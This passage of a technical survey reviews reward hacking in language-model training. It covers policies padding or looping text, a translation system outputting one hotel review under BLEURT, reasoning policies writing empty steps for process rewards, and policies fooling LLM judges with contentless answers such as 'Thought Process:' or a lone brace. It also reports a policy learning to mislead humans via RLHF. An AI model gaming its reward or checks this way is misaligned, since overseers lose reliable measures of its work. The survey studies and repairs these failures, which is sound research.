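Because the head is linear, removing p from its weights gives the same result. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) edit the weights this way in *BiasReducer*, choosing which features to remove for each new dataset. On pairs where style conflicts with human preference, the edit raised the average accuracy of five reward models from 32.8% to 50.8%, which is still only about chance. One policy trained on an edited reward model wrote 285 words per answer instead of 331, and Claude Sonnet 5 rated its answers slightly higher.

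Fein and colleagues also found that several leading reward models had overcorrected for length bias and penalized long answers. They used school mathematics problems with three answers each: a correct one of about 170 words, a wrong one of similar length, and a correct one padded to about 480 words. An older reward model from OpenAssistant barely distinguished between the correct and wrong answers of normal length, yet often scored the padded correct answer above the wrong one. Several newer models, trained on data curated to remove the bias toward wordiness, picked the correct answer less often when it was padded. Removing the length direction narrowed the gap between results on padded and normal-length answers in both kinds of model, but the same method did not work for flattery.

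A penalty that shortens answers may create other problems. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama policy with a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. Average length fell from 204 tokens to 170, but the policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed from the starting model. A likely reason is that hedging takes words and reward models tend to give it lower scores anyway, so a policy penalized for length drops it first.

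Lamparth and colleagues also retested a published method that fits a curve of score against length and subtracts it. Across all prompts together, the method reduced the average absolute correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-n sampling compares responses to a single prompt, and within prompts from a set of general instructions, four strong reward models now scored longer answers lower. In three of them, the bias was stronger than before the correction. The group therefore recommends testing a repair on the responses that a policy produces under the new reward, and measuring confidence and flattery as well as length. None of the 30 published repairs they surveyed had been tested thoroughly enough to show that a bias had been removed rather than replaced by another.

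### Where padding turns into repetition

Most of the text in these experiments is readable. It has too many words, bullet points or compliments, but it answers the question, and some readers would be happy with it. A policy has to be optimized for length much more strongly than Singhal and colleagues' policies, which had a target of 156 tokens, before its text becomes degenerate.

Kim and Seo ran that experiment as part of "reverse reward engineering", their attempt to rebuild a learned reward from features that anyone can inspect. They first rewarded a policy with one point per 100 words, with no upper target, and scored its answers with a 34-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. The gold score rose for the first 1,000 training steps and then fell steadily. By the end, the average answer had grown from 126 to 351 tokens, and the rate of repeated four-word sequences had risen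 from 0.05 to 0.32. Even so, GPT-4 rated 76.5% of the sentences as relevant to the question, down from 85.9% at the start.

Kim and Seo then multiplied the length reward by the share of three-word sequences that are distinct. This reverses the toy example's result. The ten-word sentence repeated 50 times contains 498 three-word sequences, only 10 of them distinct, so it earns 5 × 0.02 = 0.1. The correct 40-word answer earns 0.4 if it never repeats itself. In the experiment, repetition fell to 0.17, but the policy's answers still drifted off the subject, so they added a third factor for relevance to the question. For questions with a definite answer, they replaced the length reward with similarity to a reference answer.

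The gold score now rose throughout training on both datasets. On one set of instructions, GPT-4 preferred the resulting policy's answers to a fixed baseline 23.4% of the time, up from 15.9% for the starting model, while a policy trained on the gold reward model itself reached 29.1%. Training on a few countable features therefore produced about half the improvement of training on the gold reward model. The falling gold score in the first experiment also shows that a strong reward model can give lower scores to long, repetitive text. Rewarding length therefore doesn't by itself explain why some reward models give high scores to looping text, and it explains high scores for near-empty answers even less.

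## Repeated and stock phrases rewarded in translation and reasoning

A reward tied to word count favours loops because they are long. Learned scoring models can also rate repeated text highly for reasons unrelated to length. Machine translation is a clear test case because each output can be compared with a source sentence and a human reference. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained translation systems directly on learned quality scores. One system translated more than a third of its test sentences into practically the same hotel review.

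### Training a translator on a quality score

Translation researchers call an automatic quality score a "metric". BLEU, the traditional one, counts the short word sequences that a translation shares with a human reference. BLEURT and BARTScore are neural networks that score text, so they can serve as reward models, but they compute their scores differently.

BLEURT is a version of BERT, a pretrained language model, that was further trained to predict human ratings of translations. It takes a translation and a reference translation and returns a number, usually between 0 and 1. BARTScore is the logarithm of the probability that another language model, BART, assigns to a text, on the theory that BART should find better translations more probable. It uses no human ratings. For translations into German, Chinese and Finnish, Yan and colleagues used the probability of the translation given the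 source sentence. For translations into English, they combined the probability of the translation given the reference with that of the reference given the translation.

The group first trained each system in the ordinary way, by raising the probability of the human references. They then switched to minimum risk training. For each source sentence x, the system proposes 12 candidate translations, the metric compares each candidate ŷ with the reference y, and training changes the system's weights to reduce

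risk = Σ P(ŷ|x) · Δ(ŷ, y).

Here P(ŷ|x) is the system's probability for a candidate, and Δ is a loss that shrinks as the metric's score grows. If two candidates have a probability of 0.5 each and losses of 0.2 and 0.6, the risk is 0.4. Shifting the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1 lowers the risk to 0.24. Minimizing this risk is close to reinforcement learning on a reward model's score without a KL penalty.

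### A hotel review for every sentence

The English-to-German test set had 3,003 sentences. After training on BLEURT, the system translated 1,075 of them as essentially the same hotel review, with 689 in one version and 386 in another that differs only in the capitalization of one letter. The German text praises the hotel's location and staff twice and contains the non-word "hilfehilfsbereit", roughly "help-helpful".

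BLEURT scored this review 0.87 against the reference "123", 0.83 against a sentence wishing the reader sunshine, and 0.90 against the single letter "a". Training on BARTScore led to plainer repetition. The German-to-English system's two most frequent outputs, which appeared 141 and 137 times, were both strings of "Mallorca!".

The damage lowered scores on other metrics. The table gives the percentage change in each score from the end of ordinary training to the point where the metric used for training peaked. A fall of more than 100% means that the score went from positive to negative.

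| Metric used for training | Direction | That metric | BLEU | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT | English to German | +15.0 | −100.0 | −435.0 |
| BLEURT | English to Chinese | +29.0 | −96.8 | −349.4 |
| BLEURT | English to Finnish | +2.2 | −51.2 | −8.0 |
| BLEURT | German to English | +0.4 | −1.3 | +2.6 |
| BARTScore | German to English | +39.0 | −99.7 | −547.6 |
| BARTScore | Finnish to English | +1.2 | −7.9 | −2.6 |
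| COMET | English to German | +13.4 | −14.8 | +13.4 |
| UniTE, reference only | English to German | +19.1 | −31.7 | +2.7 |

The collapse depended on the metric and the translation direction. BLEURT did serious harm only to translations out of English, while BARTScore did serious harm in every direction except Finnish to English. COMET and UniTE, two other networks trained on human ratings, caused no collapse in any of the six directions.

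Training on COMET or UniTE lowered BLEU, by up to 39% for a version of UniTE that also takes the source sentence as input. Yan and colleagues suggest that the systems had switched to different words with a similar meaning. That is plausible, but no human readers checked it. COMET and UniTE are also both built on the pretrained language model XLM-RoBERTa, so a shared fault could have gone unnoticed.

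### Testing the two explanations

Yan and colleagues attribute the BLEURT failure mainly to the training corpora. The English–German data contain many hotel reviews, in which "The room was clean and comfortable" recurs almost word for word, so a translation system can easily produce such text. They suspect that BLEURT's own training data have the same bias. They attribute the BARTScore failure to the metric's reliance on probability, which gives higher scores to text that a language model generates easily.

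The corpus probably explains why the system wrote about hotels, but it explains BLEURT's high scores less well. The German-to-English system learned from the same sentence pairs in reverse, and training on BLEURT barely harmed it. The English-to-Chinese system learned from a different corpus and still collapsed. The high-scoring sentence also contains a word that isn't German, so the system is very unlikely to have memorised the whole sentence from a common review. More likely, the theme came from the corpus and training on BLEURT changed the wording.

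Training on human ratings doesn't explain BLEURT's failure either, because COMET and UniTE are trained on them too. COMET might benefit from using the source sentence, but one version of UniTE uses only the translation and the reference, as BLEURT does, and it did not fail in this way. Human raters judge attempts to translate a given sentence, so the training data for all three metrics presumably contained no hotel review paired with the reference "a". As with response C in the Bradley–Terry example, training did not determine the score for such a pair, and BLEURT's happened to be high. Yan and colleagues did not isolate what made the difference.

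Their explanation for BARTScore is much stronger. The metric failed in five of six directions and on all three language pairs. The group also tried a version that measures only the probability of the reference given the translation, ignoring how probable the translation itself is. The system then learned stock endings that it could add to a correct translation without lowering its score. The form of the bad text changed when the metric measured a different probability, as one would expect if the metric's design were at fault.

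### Why repetition becomes probable

A language model gives the word "Mallorca!" a higher probability each time it recurs, even though the word is not especially likely to begin with. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) found this effect for the vast majority of the phrases it tested, including randomly sampled ones.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured how repeating a sentence changes the probability a model assigns to each of its tokens. They took 1,000 sentences from each of three sources, one of them random words, repeated each sentence 100 times, and fed the results to a 750-million-parameter model. Over 90% of tokens had a higher probability in a sentence's second appearance than in its first. The probabilities kept rising with further repeats, up to a ceiling, and rose faster for sentences that were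 more probable to begin with.

Xu and colleagues suggest that the model learns to copy as a shortcut. Names and set phrases recur in real documents, so when the last few words match an earlier passage, the earlier continuation is a good guess. Each repeat raises the model's confidence in that guess. Human writing rarely repeats whole sentences back to back (0.02% of the time in their Wikipedia corpus), so the training data contains few examples of such repetition ending. Still, *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023) reports a strong correlation, across five datasets, between repetition in the training text and in the output.

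A filter that rejects high-perplexity text would let loops through, because repetition makes text predictable and predictable text has low perplexity. Perplexity is exp(−average log probability per token). Suppose each token in a four-token phrase has a probability of 0.05 the first time and 0.95 on every repeat. The phrase has a perplexity of 20 when it appears once and 1.4 when it appears ten times in a row. In Holtzman and colleagues' experiment, human-written web text had a perplexity of 12.38. When GPT-2 always chose the most probable next token, its text had a perplexity of 1.50, and 73.66% of its passages ended in a loop, compared with 0.28% of the human ones.

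Rejecting text with very low perplexity instead would catch loops, but also legal disclaimers and other standard wording. In *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*, Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) found both kinds of text among the most predictable output of Pythia, an open language model. They also found high-perplexity passages that made sense, and concluded that perplexity is unreliable for detecting degenerate text.

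Rising probability also weakens the KL penalty. With the numbers in the toy example, a policy that always wrote the phrase ten times would incur a penalty of about 0.7 points at β = 0.05, most of it from the first appearance. Each further repeat would add about 0.01. The earlier 50 tokens of gibberish would incur about 25 points. A reward model therefore needs to overrate a loop only slightly for the extra reward to exceed the penalty.

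Newer models still get stuck in loops. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) reports degenerate text in 6.8% of outputs generated without the usual chat formatting, ranging from 1.9% for DeepSeek models to 10.3% for Qwen models. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces repetition to patterns of internal activity in 23 models. Training on rewards changed how often a model entered the looping state but left most of the mechanism in place, whereas training on example answers altered the mechanism substantially. A policy is therefore probably already able to produce loops when reinforcement learning starts, even if it seldom does.

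### Repairs in translation and transcription

Yan and colleagues tried two repairs on the English-to-German system. The first brought back part of the ordinary training loss, which rewards the system for matching the human reference word by word:

loss = λ · (minimum risk loss) + (1 − λ) · (ordinary loss).

This loss penalizes a hotel review as output when the source sentence isn't about a hotel. With λ at 0.4 or 0.6, scores improved on metrics that learn from human ratings and stayed roughly level on BLEU and the other metrics that don't.

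The second repair was to train on two metrics at once. Combining BLEURT with BERTScore, which uses a pretrained model to compare the words of the translation and the reference, kept the system stable. Combining BLEURT with COMET raised COMET and UniTE scores by about 14.5%. The group also measured the variety of the outputs by their entropy, which was 6.58 bits after training on BLEURT alone, equivalent to about 96 equally common sentences. Both combinations restored it to 11.55 bits, which matches the human references and is the maximum for 3,003 outputs, so practically every source sentence received a different translation. Combining metrics works here because COMET gives the hotel review a low score, and it would not help if both metrics scored the same bad text highly.

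Developers can also train the text-generating model directly against loops. Xu and colleagues continued training their model on artificially repeated sentences, with a loss that lowered the probability of the repeated text at each repeat. This reduced looping without making the model worse at predicting normal text. For models that transcribe scanned documents, Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *DharmaOCR*, put looping transcriptions into preference pairs as the losing response and trained on the pairs without a separate reward model. This cut the rate of degenerate output by up to 87.6%, and their two final models looped on 0.40% and 0.20% of pages.

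### Points for every step

Training on reasoning tasks can encourage repetition in another way. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, whereas the reward models described so far score only the complete response. Reinforcement learning normally adds up the step scores, so a solution with five good steps scored 0.95 each gets 4.75, while one with 50 pointless steps scored 0.2 each gets 10.

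Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on mathematics problems. Its reward was the sum of its step scores, plus 5 points for a correct final answer. The model learned to increase its reward by writing many steps with little or no content. When asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, it wrote steps such as "Understand pattern." and "Solve.", which scored 0.98 and 0.93. Much later in the response, it wrote one-word steps such as "ready" and "nothing", which scored 0.12 and 0.13. The response earned 146.42 points in total.

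Training on the final answer alone had raised accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 24.9% to 30.6%. With the step scores added, accuracy was 11.2% after one pass through the data. The process reward model was partly at fault because it rewarded "Solve.", a step that does nothing to solve the problem. It gave the later junk low scores, but these were still above zero, so each one increased the summed reward.

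Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, measured repetition with a "repeat score". They calculated the share of two-word sequences that had appeared earlier in the response, did the same for three-word sequences, and used the larger share as the score. The ten-word sentence repeated 50 times in the earlier example would score 0.98.

The group trained a Qwen2.5 mathematics model with 7 billion parameters on three kinds of step reward, without checking final answers. The first came from an ordinary process reward model, which classifies each step as right or wrong, and the second from PQM, which learns to rank the steps within a solution. With these two, the reward climbed quickly, the repeat score came close to its maximum and accuracy fell. One response set out the formulas for an arithmetic sequence, then repeated "Let's solve the first 9 terms:" and finally produced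 only "Let" and "Let9". Another response was to a question about how many residents own diamond rings and golf clubs, but it switched to an unrelated problem about a function and looped on that.

Like a Bradley–Terry reward model, PQM determines scores only up to an additive constant. The constant doesn't affect comparisons between steps, but when step scores are summed, it adds a bonus or penalty for every extra step.

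The third kind, the group's own conditional reward model (CRM), estimates h(t), the probability that step t is the first to go wrong. The reward for the step is

r(t) = log(1 − h(t)).

Because this is never positive, an extra step can't raise the total. The total is the logarithm of the estimated probability that the whole solution is correct. If h is 0.02 at every step, a five-step solution totals −0.10 and a 50-step one −1.01. The policy trained on CRM avoided the loops, and its accuracy improved. The table shows the percentage of problems solved at the first attempt, and includes PURE, a rival method that scores a solution by its worst step.

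| Reward used for training | MATH500 | OlympiadBench | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process reward model | 71.6 | 32.5 | 10.0 | 57.5 |
| PQM | 72.0 | 34.3 | 13.3 | 52.5 |
| PURE | 76.0 | 36.7 | 26.6 | 70.0 |
| CRM | 77.8 | 39.3 | 43.3 | 67.5 |
| Final-answer check only | 76.2 | 38.0 | 30.0 | 62.5 |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so CRM's lead over the final-answer check there is just four problems. On the larger sets, CRM led by one or two points, which is still notable for a policy trained without the correct answers.

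### Limiting the total

Gao, Xu and colleagues tested two other repairs that stop a policy from getting more reward by writing more steps. "Clip" subtracts a threshold from each step's score and caps the result at zero, so good steps get zero and bad ones get a negative score. "Delta" gives each step its own score minus the next step's. When these differences are added up, every score except the first cancels, so the total can't exceed 1 however long the solution is. Using both raised accuracy on MATH to 31.4%, compared with 30.6% for the final-answer check alone, so the step scores no longer did harm but added little. A simple hand-written penalty that subtracts a fixed amount per step still left some repetitive solutions with more reward than the correct one.

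Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, developed PURE, which scores a solution by its worst step, so repeating a good step gains nothing. When they summed the step rewards instead, the policy learned to write high-scoring introductory "thinking" steps and never solved the problem. PURE matched the performance of training on final-answer checks with about 30% as many training steps, and it did best when they added such checks for a tenth of the problems. However, the checker sometimes accepted the answers of long, highly repetitive responses, and training on those responses ruined the policy within five updates.

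A policy can also exploit a reward that averages step scores. In *ScalePRM* (2025), the average over steps made up 40% of the reward, and the policy learned to dilute its mistakes with trivial correct steps. A problem that took it 19 steps early in training took 39 later, with simple additions spread over several lines.

An LLM judge can also start repeating itself in its own critiques. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a judge that earned reward when its critiques resembled human ones. Late in training, it began to repeat the same critiques, and its reward for critiques rose while its reward for correct verdicts fell. The developers then had the program that compared critiques check for repeated arguments first.

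When repetition no longer raises the reward, a policy may instead write very little. Zhang, Shan and colleagues took the logarithm of the ordinary process reward model's scores, so that every step lowered the total, and the policy's responses quickly became very short. The same happened when they replaced CRM's logarithm with the plain probability 1 − h(t). That result is harder to explain, because every step then adds to the total, which should have led the policy to write more steps. The sign of the step scores evidently isn't all that matters. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports a similar outcome for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy trained with a conventional process reward model. The policy ended up giving empty or nonsensical responses, which the reward model scored highly.

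## Near-empty answers accepted as correct

A policy trained on an LLM judge's verdicts can also learn to write almost nothing. Zhao, Liu and colleagues discovered this when one of their training runs collapsed, as they report in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). They were training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to answer 30,000 questions that had reference answers. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, received the question, the model's response and the reference answer. It was to reply YES if the response's final answer matched the reference, and each YES earned one point of reward.

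Early in the run, the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and stayed there. When later given 5,000 new questions, the trained policy answered 94% of them with only the words "Thought Process:". About 5% more of its answers were one of twelve similar openers, such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked roughly 90% of these responses correct.

The run had a KL penalty, but its coefficient β was only 0.01. If the starting model wrote only "Thought Process:" in one of every 10,000 responses, a policy that always did so would incur a penalty of about 0.09 points and earn about 0.9.

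### Ten responses with nothing in them

Zhao and colleagues then skipped the training and gave judges ten contentless responses: a blank space, a full stop, a comma, a colon, "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", "Solution", and the Chinese, Japanese and Spanish words for "solution". General-purpose judges had instructions to reply NO to any unclear, incomplete or ambiguous response. Every YES was therefore a mistake, and the false positive rate is the share of YES verdicts.

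The roughly 18,000 questions came from five datasets. One covers many school and university subjects, NaturalReasoning has open-ended questions, and GSM8K has grade-school arithmetic. MATH and AIME have competition problems, and AIME's are harder. The table gives the false positive rate, in per cent, averaged over the ten responses. General-Verifier is a small model fine-tuned to check answers.

| Judge | Many subjects | NaturalReasoning | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | All five |
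|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 66.2 | 76.6 | 83.4 | 87.7 | 89.1 | 80.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4 | 62.3 | 87.6 | 78.7 | 54.0 | 66.8 |
| GPT-4o | 10.4 | 20.2 | 21.5 | 17.5 | 3.6 | 14.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0 | 15.2 | 12.8 | 22.1 | 3.9 | 12.6 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7 | 2.6 | 4.7 | 25.6 | 28.2 | 12.4 |
| General-Verifier | 4.6 | 6.1 | 9.4 | 13.8 | 14.7 | 9.7 |
| o1 | 0.9 | 4.8 | 17.6 | 6.3 | 0.4 | 6.0 |

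These rates are the same in the paper's first version, from July 2025, and in the later one, which adds several tests.

Acceptance rates vary widely around the averages, depending on the dataset and the response. Claude 4 never accepted a blank space on the many-subject questions, but it accepted one on 57.7% of MATH problems. On AIME, General-Verifier accepted "Thought process:" 87.0% of the time and a full stop 0.0% of the time. A developer who tried a few bad responses on one dataset could easily conclude that either judge was safe.

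Ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal the problem either, because most of the responses in them are real attempts at the question. On VerifyBench, a public test of how well judges compare answers with references, Llama-3-70B scored 92.5% and Qwen2.5-72B scored 94.3%.

Blocking the ten phrases wouldn't solve the problem. Zhao and colleagues searched 1.5 million short sentences and words for ones similar in meaning to the English openers, and tested six of them on GPT-4o. It accepted "Let's do this step by step." as a correct answer to 50.0% of GSM8K questions, and "mental process" to 16.1%.

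Judges that compare two responses without a reference answer have a similar weakness. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Zheng, Pang and colleagues reached an 86.5% win rate on a popular test of chat models by giving the same irrelevant reply to every question.

### Do large judges answer the question themselves?

Zhao and colleagues tested seven Qwen2.5 models as judges, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and found that the false positive rate went up and down as size increased. The smallest model had the lowest rate but was useless as a judge, since its agreement with GPT-4o on real answers was 0.10 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The rate rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

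The group suspects that the largest models solve the question themselves, then compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of with the response. The two match, so the judge replies YES regardless of the response. The paper's first version presents this as something the group saw in the largest models. The later version describes the behaviour as occasional in Claude 4 and infrequent in other models, and offers the rest as a hypothesis.

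Removing the question from the prompt partly tests whether false positives occur because the judge tries to solve the question itself, since it can't solve a question it hasn't seen. With Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, the false positive rate fell from 87.6% to 0.0% on GSM8K, from 54.0% to 0.0% on AIME and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. On NaturalReasoning it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so false positives on open-ended questions must also have another cause. Zhao and colleagues recommend leaving the question out for mathematics, but warn that in other subjects a judge often needs the question to tell whether two answers are equivalent.

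If the guess is right, a judge should also make most of its mistakes on questions it can solve, since its own answer matches the reference only when it gets the question right. The rates for Qwen2.5-72B, GPT-4o and o1 fit this, falling steadily from GSM8K to MATH to AIME as the problems get harder. But the rates for Llama-3-70B and Claude 4 rise in the same order, even though Claude 4 is the model in which the group noticed the behaviour. Self-solving may account for some judges' errors, but it's unlikely to be the whole explanation.

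*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) provides separate evidence that judges rely on their own knowledge. Judges tended to ignore a reference answer that conflicted with that knowledge, and replacing the reference with one that matched it barely changed their accuracy. The experiment changed the reference, not the response, so it doesn't show that judges overlook an empty response.

Asking the judge to reason first had mixed results. Zhao and colleagues told four judges to think step by step, sampled five verdicts for each response and took the majority. The share of contentless responses that Qwen2.5-72B accepted fell from 51.4% to 5.3% on the many-subject questions but rose from 87.6% to 95.5% on GSM8K. Qwen2.5-7B had been one of the more robust judges on GSM8K, but its rate rose from 12.8% to 87.6%. The two Llama models mostly improved on mathematics, though Llama-3-70B still accepted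 82.8% of the contentless responses on MATH.

Voting helps only when a judge is usually right. If each of five independent votes has a 20% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong about 6% of the time, but if that chance is 90%, the majority is wrong about 99% of the time. The jump for Qwen2.5-7B is far too large to come from voting alone, so writing out the reasoning must have made that judge worse. The group didn't test the two techniques separately.

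### When the pipeline cuts the text

A near-empty response sometimes results from software between the policy and the judge, which may shorten a response or leave out material that the judge needs. The verdict is then weak evidence of how the judge would evaluate the full text.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (ICLR 2025) describes an experiment in which a policy answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers. The code cut each story to 482 tokens, usually too little to answer the question, and the reward model never saw the story. Accuracy fell slightly as the reward rose. When other researchers gave both models the full story and switched to a newer policy that reasoned step by step, accuracy rose with the reward. When they put the cuts back in the new setup, accuracy was much lower than with full stories but didn't fall during training, so the cuts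 probably weren't the only cause of the original result. The original paper's lead author replied that hiding the story from the reward model was deliberate, to imitate people who have no time to check a long text.

Zhao and colleagues gave the judges all ten strings uncut, with the full question and reference, so truncation can't explain the false positives in their test. It may still have affected how some judges treat fragments. The prompt for Multi-sub RM, a version of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned as a judge, describes the solution as "incomplete" and labels it "Final Step Only". A judge that normally receives fragments may be less likely to reject one, although the same prompt instructs it to reject anything incomplete.

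### Training on first sentences

Zhao and colleagues' fix deliberately uses truncation. They started with the 160,000 examples used to train Multi-sub RM. Each contains a question, a reference answer, a response written by a 7-billion-parameter model, and a YES or NO label from Qwen2.5-72B.

They picked 20,000 of the questions at random, had GPT-4o-mini answer them step by step, and kept only the first sentence of each answer, which usually restates the task. One begins "To solve the problem, we need to find the mode, median, and average". They labelled all 20,000 sentences NO, added them to the original data, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B on the resulting 180,000 examples. The training data contained none of the ten test responses.

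The repaired 7-billion-parameter judge, Master-RM-7B, had an average false positive rate of 0.1%, and its highest rate for any response on any dataset was 2.9%. The larger repaired judge averaged 0.8%, with a high of 5.4%. The repair didn't obviously make the judges reject more good answers. Master-RM-7B's agreement with human verdicts was 0.90, compared with 0.91 for Multi-sub RM. Its accuracy was half a point lower on VerifyBench and about two points higher on the harder version.

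Multi-sub RM already accepted only 1.1% of contentless responses on average, compared with 12.6% for Qwen2.5-7B, the model it was trained from. Most of the improvement therefore came before anyone added truncated answers to the training data. Some of it may be due to Multi-sub RM's different prompt, but the rest must come from training on comparisons between real attempts and reference answers. The labels came from Qwen2.5-72B, which itself accepts two thirds of contentless responses. Its mistakes did little harm here, presumably because the data contained few such responses.

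Multi-sub RM had not been trained on responses that never reach an answer. On NaturalReasoning, it accepted a blank space 11.5% of the time and "Thought process:" 10.9%. Adding the truncated sentences to its training data cut its average acceptance rate for such responses on NaturalReasoning from 5.2% to 0.7%. The model, prompt and original data were unchanged, which is good evidence that missing training examples caused the remaining errors. The new examples were all English sentences, yet the retrained model also rejected punctuation and foreign words, so it had learned more than a list of banned phrases. Adversarial training of scalar reward models is similar, but uses a search to find the bad text.

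A lack of training examples is a weaker explanation for why Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o accept near-empty answers. Neither model was trained specifically for this task, and their prompt already included instructions for handling incomplete responses.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward checks, points out that Zhao and colleagues tested the repair only on fixed responses and didn't train a policy against the repaired judge. The survey also describes a similar repair that other researchers tested in training. Of 10 policies trained against the original judge, 5 collapsed on MATH problems within about 170 steps, mostly into empty outputs. Fine-tuning the judge on tokens it had wrongly accepted prevented every such collapse, but a new search still found tokens that the repaired judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

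### A lone brace that passed for 0.3

Near-empty answers also fooled a judge that its developers had trained to be more accurate. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) studied "verifiers", which are programs and models that check mathematical answers against a reference. Programs that follow fixed rules almost never accept a wrong answer, but those in this study rejected about 14% of correct answers, for example when the answer was 45° and the reference was π/4. The group therefore had an LLM judge recheck the rejected answers.

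At first the judge was an off-the-shelf DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters. With this judge, the policy, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, averaged 57.3% on six mathematics tests, compared with 55.0% when it trained on the rules alone. The group then fine-tuned the judge on about 20,000 of its own verdicts that agreed with GPT-4o's. Among the answers that the rules had rejected, the fine-tuned judge accepted 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and its YES verdicts were right more often.

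Training with the better judge produced a worse policy. After about 450 training steps, the reward jumped while the success rate, measured separately by GPT-4o, fell steeply. The policy had begun to answer with a single symbol such as "{" or a long string of random characters. Its best average before the collapse was 55.6%. The same collapse happened with a second set of mathematics problems and with general science questions.

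One of the judge's written explanations shows how a single brace can be accepted as correct. The problem was to compute 1/10 + 2/20 + 3/30, and the reference answer was 0.3. The judge treated the policy's brace as the set {0.3} and accepted it on the grounds that a set with one number is equivalent to that number. The judge had completed the response with the 0.3 from the reference.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues then tested 13 kinds of bad response on 471 problems, including single symbols, gibberish, bare claims of correctness and fake instructions to the judge. The fine-tuned judge accepted 18.8% of them, up from 12.3% before fine-tuning. Two versions of xVerify, a judge that gives a verdict without written reasoning, accepted only 0.1% and 0.4%. When they trained a policy with the larger xVerify model, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's check throughout training.

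Huang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that xVerify is robust because it writes no reasoning that a bad response could steer, and because its training concentrated on separating right answers from wrong ones. The second reason looks stronger. In Zhao and colleagues' main test, Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B also had to reply YES or NO without written reasoning, yet they accepted most of the contentless responses. Multi-sub RM, which was trained to separate right answers from wrong ones, accepted few.

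The two papers report very different false positive rates for Qwen2.5-72B, probably mostly because their prompts differed. Zhao and colleagues found that it accepted a colon 49% to 91% of the time, depending on the dataset. Huang, Zeng and colleagues found that it accepted only 0.4% of single symbols, but they left out the question when they tested general-purpose models and told the judge to reject nonsense such as random strings. The false positive rate therefore depends on the prompt as well as the judge.

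### Judges of 2026

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) repeated the test on two newer open models, using the prompt that omits the question. Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of the 471 problems, "True" on 0.4%, and none of the other 12 strings. Qwen3.6-35B accepted "Thought process:" on 3.2% but "{" on 84.7%, despite the instruction to reject nonsense. The group didn't retest the strongest commercial judges.

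A judge's mistake can only spoil training if the policy makes use of it. Lyu and colleagues measure this with "exposure", the number of rewarded bad responses to expect in each training step:

exposure = (responses per step) × (share that are this string) × (judge's false positive rate).

With 256 responses per step, a policy that writes "{" 4% of the time would receive about 8.7 undeserved rewards per step from Qwen3.6-35B, and one that writes it 0.3% of the time would receive about 0.65.

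The group fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter policy to write 14 kinds of bad response at chosen rates, then trained it against various judges. In 12 of the main runs, the policy learned to exploit the judge. The first string it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest false positive rate in only 6. Without the initial fine-tuning, only 19 of the policy's 174,760 responses fell into any of the 14 kinds, and it didn't exploit the judge within 300 steps.

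This may explain why Zhao and colleagues' policy settled on "Thought Process:". Language models often begin their answers with phrases like that, so a policy can find the reward just by stopping early. It may also explain why no policy in the earlier work on mathematics exploited the off-the-shelf DeepSeek judge during training, even though the judge accepted many bad responses in tests. Lyu and colleagues found that this judge accepted "{" on 13% of problems and "Thought process:" on 37%, compared with 63% and 61% for the fine-tuned version. In their own experiments, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs on hard problems and the original in one.

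A predictable mistake does far more damage than a random one of the same size. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a Qwen2.5 policy was trained with rewards reversed on a random 40% of questions. It still scored 72.0% on a set of MATH problems, compared with 75.9% when trained with correct rewards. The policy could not learn which questions would have reversed rewards, but a policy can write "Thought Process:" in any answer.

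The difficulty of the questions matters as well. Lyu and colleagues trained with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that compares each response with others to the same prompt. In a group of eight, if the judge accepts a share q of the responses, each accepted one gets a weight of

√(7(1 − q) / 8q).

An accepted response has a weight of 2.5 when it is the only one of eight that the judge accepts, as on a hard problem, and 0.7 when it is one of five accepted, as on an easy problem. A "{" that the judge wrongly accepts on a hard problem is often the only success in its group, so training reinforces it strongly. In the main experiments, policies exploited the judge in 12 of the 21 prepared runs on hard problems and in none of the runs on easy ones.

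## Three leading reward models and the bad text each one liked

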